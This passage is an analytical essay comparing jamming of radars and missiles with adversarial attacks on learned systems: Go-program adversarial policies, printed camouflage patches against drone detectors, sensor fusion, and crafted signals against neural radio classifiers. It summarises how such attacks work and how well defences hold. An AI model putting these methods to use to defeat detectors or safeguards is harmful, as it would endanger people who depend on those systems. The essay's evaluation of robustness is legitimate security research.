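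Chaff was an important part of the Israeli defence. The boats fired rockets that spread it at a distance to give the Syrian and Egyptian crews false targets, and fired more chaff close by to draw off missiles already in flight. They also jammed the missiles' radars. Because the Styx had about twice the range of Israel's own Gabriel missile, the Israelis tempted their opponents to fire from far away, then closed in once the enemy boats had used up the two or four missiles each carried.

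The targets had also changed. The *Eilat* was a large, old destroyer with no good defence against guided missiles, while Israel's boats in 1973 were small, fast and designed for missile combat. The 50 misses therefore reflect the whole Israeli system, including its boats and training, not just chaff. The CIA contrasted the navy's performance with the overconfidence of Israel's army and air force before the war.

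### Protection without kills

Air defences can protect troops, bridges and cities without shooting anything down, as the CIA concluded about Arab defences in the 1973 war. Werrell puts the Israeli loss rate in that war at just over 1 per cent of sorties, down from 4 per cent in 1967, although the number of aircraft lost roughly doubled. An analyst could therefore report that Arab air defences had become less deadly, based on the loss rate, or more deadly, based on the number of aircraft lost. Neither figure shows that Israeli aircraft did much less damage to Arab armies than in 1967.

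The missile ratio excludes pilots who avoid the missile zones. Gryaznov counts 30,946 American sorties over North Vietnam between July 1966 and January 1967, but only 1,302 aircraft entering the missile zone around Hanoi and Haiphong. Many of the others had targets elsewhere, but he also reports that in some months 30 to 50 per cent of aircraft avoided the missile battalions' zones.

Losses per sortie can make an attacker look more successful than it was. The Americans lost 11 aircraft in 871 sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge, a rate of 1.3 per cent, but failed to put it out of use. On 13 May 1972 four flights of F-4s with guided bombs brought down its western span without losing an aircraft. The better bombs saved aircraft mainly by making hundreds of further sorties unnecessary, which the loss rate per sortie doesn't capture.

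Yugoslavia's air defences performed very poorly in 1999 when measured by missiles fired per aircraft downed. Most estimates put the number of missiles fired in the hundreds, and they shot down only two aircraft, though one more would have cut the ratio by a third. *Surface to Air Missile Effectiveness in Past Conflicts* (Kopp, 2010) argues that the crews achieved more than the ratio shows. Most of the SA-6 crews survived by hiding, moving and limiting their transmissions. NATO fired 743 anti-radiation missiles to little effect and had to keep sending jammers and radar hunters, which Kopp believes multiplied the cost of each bomb dropped. He wrote to warn Western officials against underrating Russian missiles, so he had a reason to stress the crews' successes. NATO still flew over Yugoslavia for the whole campaign, but it spent more to do so than its aircraft losses alone would indicate.

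### What each side spends

Comparing costs accounts for some of these effects. The simplest comparison is between the price of the missiles and the price of the aircraft. Nalty values an F-4 at $2 million. At 18 missiles per aircraft, the missiles cost less than the F-4 if each is cheaper than about $111,000. The break-even price falls to about $35,000 at 57 missiles per aircraft and to under $19,000 at 107. Successful jamming therefore makes each kill more expensive, even when some missiles still hit.

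A fuller calculation would add the defender's missile crews and radars, and the attacker's jammers, escorts and radar hunters. During Linebacker I the US Air Force flew 9,315 sorties, of which 2,346 attacked North Vietnamese installations. Each attack sortie therefore needed about three supporting sorties, not counting tankers and reconnaissance aircraft. Missiles were only one reason for this support, because some escorts were there to counter enemy fighters.

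Missile prices matter less when one side cannot buy more at any price. North Vietnam received its missiles from the Soviet Union, so deliveries limited how many its crews could fire. By the end of Linebacker II, another missile in Hanoi was worth far more than it had cost to build.

### Measuring attacks on learned systems

Missiles per aircraft measures the performance of the weapon that is under attack. Researchers who study learned systems usually measure the attack, using the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs the system first handled correctly that it gets wrong after the attack. In RAND's theft experiment, the rate was 89 per cent (65 ÷ 73) for an attacker with a complete copy of the model and 75 per cent (55 ÷ 73) for an attacker with no inside knowledge. Against the leading CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard, it is about 21 per cent (20 ÷ 94). This is a large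 improvement, although the tests used different attacks.

Like the missile ratio, the attack success rate depends heavily on the opponent. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested adaptive attacks against 12 language-model defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although the designers of most of these defences had reported rates near zero.

The rate also doesn't measure the attacker's effort. Testers can count queries, the inputs an attacker submits to the system before one succeeds. If each query has an independent 1 per cent chance of succeeding, an attacker needs 100 on average and has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding within the first 100. A limit of ten queries would cut that chance to about 10 per cent. But an attacker who develops the attack on a substitute model needs no queries to the real one, so a high query count can make a system look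 safer than it is. Testers can also count expert hours, which include work on a substitute but depend on the experts' skill and tools.

#### One success, used many times

A missile crew needed more missiles for each new aircraft, whereas someone attacking a learned system may need to find a successful method only once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army tests 10,000 camouflage patterns on a copy of the enemy's model before it finds one that hides a truck. Its success rate is then 0.01 per cent, which makes the model seem very secure. The army paints the pattern on its trucks, and it works in 800 of the next 1,000 encounters. The overall success rate is now about 7 per cent, which is far too high to describe the search and far too low to describe the pattern's 80 per cent success rate in use.

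The damage depends on how often the pattern works, how often the army uses it, and how long the enemy takes to respond:

trucks missed = success rate in use × encounters per day × days until the fix

If an attack succeeds in 80 per cent of 50 encounters a day, the model misses 800 trucks in the 20 days before it is fixed. Halving the repair time halves that number, while doubling the effort needed to find the attack only delays its first success. The owner of a model therefore needs to know the success rate of the best attack anyone has found, which is hidden by an average that includes all the failed attempts.

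Electronic warfare had repeatable successes as well. When American pods began jamming the SA-2's beacon in December 1967, crews could use the same technique on every flight. Learned systems differ partly in degree, because an attacker can search for a technique by computer with little effort and copy the result exactly. Painting trucks is slower than copying a file, and RAND's printed patches stopped working at a distance, so the success rate in the field might be far below 80 per cent.

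Time to failure, the period between a system's introduction and the first attack that works reliably, would capture some of this. For the Excalibur shell in Ukraine, it was somewhere between six weeks and several months. For a model that searches images for vehicles, the failure can be recorded only once someone notices the vehicles it missed. A long time to failure might mean that the model is strong, that nobody has attacked it, or that its owner has not been checking.

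#### Cost per hit

Cost per hit can show when an imperfect system is still worth using. The Ukrainian drones that CSIS studied hit their targets about 15 per cent of the time under manual control and 75 per cent with autonomous guidance, taking the middle of each range. If a drone costs $500 (an invented price) and a guidance module $100, a hit costs about $3,300 with manual drones and $800 with guided ones. If Russian camouflage cut the guided drones' success rate to 40 per cent, a hit would cost $1,500, still less than half the manual figure. The module would pay for itself unless the rate fell below 18 per cent.

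This calculation assumes that a failure loses only the drone. It would be wrong for a weapon that sometimes hit friendly vehicles, because a few such errors could do more harm than losing all the drones the weapon saved.

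## Whether learned systems fail differently

The cost calculation for drone guidance modules depended on how much camouflage would reduce the hit rate. Engineers can use power, bandwidth and distance to calculate how much noise jamming will degrade a radar's performance. Many researchers doubt that anyone can make a similar calculation for a learned system, because a small, unexpected change to its input can cause a large error. If they are right, eighty years of experience with jammed radars may be a poor guide to military AI.

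### Small changes that add up

The simplest learned system is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to ε and wants to raise the score. They add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract it wherever the weight is negative. Every change then pushes the same way, and the score rises by

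ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Each change is small, but there are n of them. This is why the ship classifier described earlier, with 3,072 inputs and weights of 0.01, could have its total fall by 0.96 when each colour value moved by 3 per cent.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each input moves up or down by ε at random, the typical shift is ε multiplied by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For the ship classifier that is about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller than the shift from the deliberate attack. With n inputs of equal weight the ratio is √n, so for a camera with 3 million colour values it would be about 1,700. A tester who only adds random noise could therefore pass a model that a deliberate attack would easily defeat.

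Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy suggested in 2014 that neural networks are vulnerable because they respond almost linearly to small changes in their input. The fast gradient sign method, which RAND used in its theft experiment, follows from this idea. Real networks are not exactly linear, so the linear formula is only a guide. Adversarial training can reduce the vulnerability.

Some engineered systems also add up many inputs. A radar's pulse-compression filter, for example, computes a weighted sum of many samples of the returning signal, which is why a jammer that replays the radar's code can exploit it. The radar's engineers chose the code, so they know exactly which signal will exploit the filter, whereas a neural network's owner has to search for such signals.

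### Useful patterns that people do not notice

The linear argument doesn't explain why an adversarial example made for one model so often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues offered an explanation in 2019. They argued that pictures contain faint patterns that really do help to identify objects, but that people don't notice and a small change can reverse. They tested this on CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny pictures:

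1. They altered each picture slightly so that a trained network gave it a different label, chosen at random. A dog might now count as a cat.
2. They replaced the correct label with the new one. To a person, nearly all the pictures now seemed to have the wrong label.
3. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

The new network got 63 per cent right. If it had learned only what people see, it should have done no better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The slight alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real cats and dogs. Two networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn the same patterns, so an attack on those patterns fools both.

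Camouflage can exploit this too, at least in simulation. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, describes angular patterns in ordinary camouflage colours, designed to defeat one version of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors. When computer-generated people wore the most effective pattern, the detector's average precision was 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.70 for a random pattern in the same colours. The patterns also lowered the scores of other YOLO detectors by 0.18 to 0.51, with an average drop of 0.37.

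These detectors had all learned from the same public image dataset, which makes a pattern that fools one more likely to fool the others. Changing the patterns' colour palette largely cancelled their effect, so dust or fading might too. Nobody has yet tested the patterns on real cloth.

Engineers have also relied on features that an enemy could change. American warning receivers used the doubling of Fan Song's pulse rate, and the AIM-9P's seeker probably relied on peculiarities of American flares. But people could identify those features once the equipment had failed. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, analysts might study a successful camouflage pattern and still not know why it works.

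### Go programs and failures that nobody had listed

An engineer who knows that a radar swings its beam in a circle can predict that angle deception will work against it. Nobody can list a large network's weaknesses this way, because no engineer wrote the rules it follows. The best evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. A Go program should be easier to defend than a battlefield system, because the best programs play far better than people, the rules limit what an attacker can do, and the programs are designed to face an opponent.

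In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, a strong program that learns by playing itself. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games, although amateurs can beat it. Its cyclic attack gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, which KataGo doesn't defend in time. Human experts learned the attack and used it without a computer's help.

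Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from cyclic positions. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the program trained against it. For the third, they built a program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from the usual type.

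Practice on cyclic positions stopped the original attacker completely, and the program from the ninth round could beat every earlier attacker. The table gives the results against newly trained attackers. A program with more search examines more positions before each move, and about 64 positions per move are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's wins |
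|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same network, different attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| More practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and training | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same network, different attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker in the first row used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. Training that attacker took 6 per cent of the computing used for the network it beat.

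The defender had some advantages. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, so blocking a known attack takes relatively little computing. More search also helps. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the 65 per cent in the second row fell to 27 per cent when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. A weapon that has to react within seconds might not have time for a comparable search.

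Most of the new attacks were also variations on the old one. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that two attacks with different names were both still cyclic. People can therefore describe this failure and easily teach a novice to avoid it, but training has not taught the program to do so. Radar engineers who understood angle deception could remove its cause by switching to monopulse. Go researchers have not found a comparable design change, and tests with a vision transformer ruled out the cause they most suspected.

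Researchers can sometimes trace a failure inside a network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied puzzles that the chess program Leela Chess Zero got wrong. In many of them, the middle layers of its network had found the right move, but later layers replaced it with a safer one. When the researchers weakened this preference for safety, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. But they already knew which puzzles it had failed, and they faced no opponent looking for new failures.

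Defences have failed in a similar way outside Go. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that PATROL, a defence tested in the war game StarCraft II, collapsed when the number of attackers changed and the attackers trained again.

The Go results are more than two years old. KataGo's training site lists stronger networks released since then, including a large one in April 2026, but nobody seems to have published a comparable attack on them. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July. Shin had a two-stone head start and seems to have won by ordinary good play, so the match is not evidence about the cyclic weakness.

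### One flaw in every copy

An army can put the same model in thousands of drones. Suppose that each of five drones misses 20 per cent of the vehicles it passes. If they fail independently, all five will miss the same vehicle only 0.03 per cent of the time. But if they run identical software, and the enemy has painted 20 per cent of its vehicles with a pattern that always defeats it, all five will miss every one of those vehicles. Testing one drone at a time would show a 20 per cent miss rate in both cases.

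Using several different models may not solve this. The original cyclic attacker beat other Go programs without further training. It won 2.5 per cent of games against the vision transformer, which had a different design and had learned only from its own games.

Older systems also had shared flaws. No American jamming pod with the usual settings worked against the Fan Song radars that changed frequency in November 1967. A shared flaw can also have a shared fix, and here one order to change the settings was enough.

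Radars of the same type also varied more in use than copies of a model do, because their crews acted differently. One crew might switch off early, another might track by eye, and a third might fire without preparing properly. Egypt also mixed several types of missile. A drone force has neither kind of variety unless its owner deliberately adds it, and the Go results suggest that using different networks trained in similar ways may not add enough.

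### Printed patches and a real Jeep

Most of this evidence comes from tests run on computers, where the attacker controls every pixel or move. RAND's drone test is the best-known evidence that conditions in the field are different. Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a remote site with dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (120 metres). They ran the video through three detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead pictures. They knew everything about these detectors and designed the patches to withstand printing and changes of scale.

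Digital versions of the patches had almost blinded all three detectors, but the printed ones worked only up to an altitude of about 100 feet. At that height, they still made two of the detectors register the Jeep as two objects. Higher up, the camera could no longer distinguish the pattern.

The detectors were a poor match for the site, since none had a category for Jeeps and one often classified the Jeep as a building. This should have made the attacker's task easier, which strengthens RAND's conclusion. But the test involved one vehicle, one place and one method of making patches. The 100-foot limit also depends on the camera, since one with twice as many pixels across the same view could resolve the pattern from twice as far away.

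#### A glimpse every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argue that even a nearly perfect patch would fail against video. If the patch works in 99 per cent of frames, then at 30 frames a second the detector still picks up the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, which they consider enough for a good program to follow it.

This assumes that each frame is an independent chance to detect the vehicle, as they acknowledge in a note to their study. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. Suppose the patch's success depends on light and viewing angle, and these change little over five seconds. Five seconds of video then provide one chance instead of 150, and the average wait is about 500 seconds, or more than eight minutes. If the drone hovers at an angle where the patch works, it may never detect the vehicle.

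Related errors also help the defender in one way. A tracking program may ignore a detection that lasts only one frame, because detectors sometimes report things that aren't there. If the program requires two detections in a row and every frame is independent, the average wait is 10,100 frames, or 5.6 minutes. When conditions change slowly, a vehicle that becomes visible stays visible for many frames, so the program has more evidence that the vehicle is real.

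The estimate of 3.3 seconds is therefore too short for a patch that works 99 per cent of the time, but few printed patches are likely to come close to that rate. If the patch worked 90 per cent of the time, the average wait would be about 50 seconds even with related errors, so a drone that could watch for several minutes would probably find the vehicle.

### Physical tests since RAND's

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) is the most direct challenge to RAND's limit. Woo and Lee put printed patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on car roofs and filmed them from 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. Like RAND's researchers, they had full knowledge of the detector.

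At 40 metres, the roof patches cut the detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its usual level. At 60 metres, twice RAND's limit, the range was 21 to 75 per cent. Patches placed around the car were the most effective in simulation but did worse outdoors, which supports RAND's warning about relying on digital tests.

Woo and Lee measured the detector's average confidence in these outdoor tests, not how often it missed the car. Suppose a car normally scores 0.9 and the detector reports anything above 0.5. The detector would miss the car if its score fell to 34 per cent of the usual level, or 0.31, but would still report it at 75 per cent, or 0.67.

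The simulations also tested a random pattern on the roof. It cut the detector's mean average precision from 56 to 20 per cent, while the designed patch cut it to 6 per cent. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the design, and the detector's confidence did fall much further with the designed patch. But the random pattern caused more than two-thirds as large a drop in precision as the designed patch. This fits RAND's finding that ordinary methods of hiding are often cheaper and more practical.

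*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) reviews several other overhead tests, which had mixed results. In one, patches on and near cars still worked after printing. In another, patches became less effective as the camera moved away.

Attacks have worked better at ground level, but the tests there are easier. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes volunteers who wore printed patches and became effectively invisible to the detectors. Some tests described as physical use miniature vehicles. The cars in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) were 1:24 scale models. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100 per cent success rate, but from only a few pictures of an 18-centimetre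 plastic car in front of a projected background. Tests on these miniatures cannot reproduce haze, mud or a shaking camera on a distant drone.

The newer work overturns RAND's figure of 100 feet as a general limit, but not its finding that patches lose their effect with distance. A surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet (7,600 metres), the height in RAND's more realistic example, would be more than a hundred times as far away as Woo and Lee's drone. A small attack drone, by contrast, flies right up to its target. At 25 metres a second, it would cover the last 60 metres in 2.4 seconds. A patch might make it lose the target in that time, or might take effect too late to matter.

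### Fooling several sensors at once

RAND's recommended protections include distance and the use of several kinds of sensor. Zhang and colleagues point out that a printed patch does not affect radar images or the interception of radio signals. In *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, written at the US Army Research Laboratory, Kott and Stump (2019) similarly expected armies to protect learned systems by checking them against other models and other kinds of data.

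The benefit depends on how the army combines the sensors' reports. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three sensors each miss 20 per cent of real vehicles and report a false one at 5 per cent of empty places, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for reporting a vehicle | Vehicles missed | Missed if the enemy blinds one sensor | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two sensors agree | 10% | 36% | 0.7% |
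| Any one sensor is enough | 0.8% | 4% | 14% |

A majority vote among sensors suppresses false reports, but once the enemy blinds one sensor, the vote misses more vehicles than a single working sensor would. Accepting a report from any one sensor makes it much harder for the enemy to hide vehicles but much easier to use decoys.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving Uber test car that hit and killed a pedestrian as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona in March 2018. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded the record of her movements each time, so it never determined that she was crossing the car's path. A majority vote among the sensors would not have helped, since two of the three failed to identify her correctly.

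Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping a continuous record of every object, even when its label changes. Uber later made a similar change, and American accident investigators concluded that it would have prevented the collision. The networks' labels were unstable, but the rule that turned this instability into a collision was ordinary code that an engineer could find and correct.

*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) presents an adversarial attack on detectors that combine visible and infrared cameras. In 2022, RAND had written that such attacks were limited to one kind of sensor at a time. *AdvDyn* (2026) describes a patch for military use that can adapt its infrared pattern to its surroundings by electrically changing how much heat it gives off. Fooling a camera and a radar together is still harder, but an old-fashioned decoy with a heater and metal reflectors could deceive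 cameras, infrared sensors and radars without its designers needing any knowledge of the networks behind them.

### Neural networks inside radars and radios

When a radar or radio receiver uses a neural network to recognise signals, an enemy can attack the physics, the network or both. Attacking the network might save a lot of power. If a linear classifier uses 128 samples of a signal, a crafted signal that pushes every sample in the harmful direction needs only 1/128 of the power of random noise to move the score as far. At that ratio, a jammer of less than a watt could replace a 100-watt noise jammer. In 2018 Sadeghi and Larsson found that crafted signals did far more damage than ordinary jamming to a network that recognises types of radio transmission, though they tested this in simulation.

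In the field, the crafted signal would have to be synchronized with the real one, and reflections from the ground would distort it on the way. Noise does not require such precision, and it did more damage in RAND's audio tests, in which a program identified speakers from their voices. A crafted attack too faint for people to hear cut the program's accuracy from 82 to 70 per cent, while ordinary static cut it to 56 per cent.

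The comparison puts the crafted attack at a slight disadvantage, because its inventors designed it for programs that turn speech into text. Zhang and colleagues used it to make one such program transcribe a recording of "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". But when they sent recordings over a real radio link, the static was so heavy that the program could not transcribe even the unaltered ones. This physical failure hid the learned system's vulnerability to the attack. A later attack by Chen and colleagues succeeded 70 to 100 per cent of the time when played through the air, but laboratory tests of this kind usually take place in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

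The balance is similar for radar images. An enemy could use digital radio-frequency memory to insert false objects into an image and deceive both the network and any person who checked it. Zhang and colleagues see no reason why an enemy who can do that would use a signal that fools only the network.

A learned classifier makes the burn-through calculation less reliable. The formula uses m, the ratio of jamming to echo at which the radar stops working. Engineers can measure m against noise, but it might be far lower against a crafted signal, and they would know only the lowest value their own attacks had found. The radar could detect an aircraft's echo while the network labelled it a bird.

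### Engineered and learned systems compared

The evidence on engineered systems comes mostly from war, and the evidence on learned systems mostly from laboratories and games.

| Property | Engineered systems | Learned systems | How firm is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause known | Usually, once engineers can examine the failure | Sometimes, and often only in part | Firm for radar; for learned systems, mostly from games and image tests |
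| Limit known | Often calculable, if intelligence about the enemy is right | Provable for very small changes; roughly set by distance for printed patches | Firm for noise jamming; moderate for patches, with few outdoor tests |
| Repair lasting | Yes, if a new design removes the cause; otherwise until the enemy adapts | Good against the known attack, but new attackers have usually succeeded | Strong for Go up to 2024; almost none from combat |
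| Failure shared | By equipment of the same type and settings | By every copy, and often by other models trained in similar ways | Strong on computers; weak in the field |
| Attack cost | High: jammers, aircraft and trials against enemy equipment | Low for a search by computer; much higher for an attack that works outdoors | Moderate; few tests measure the full cost |
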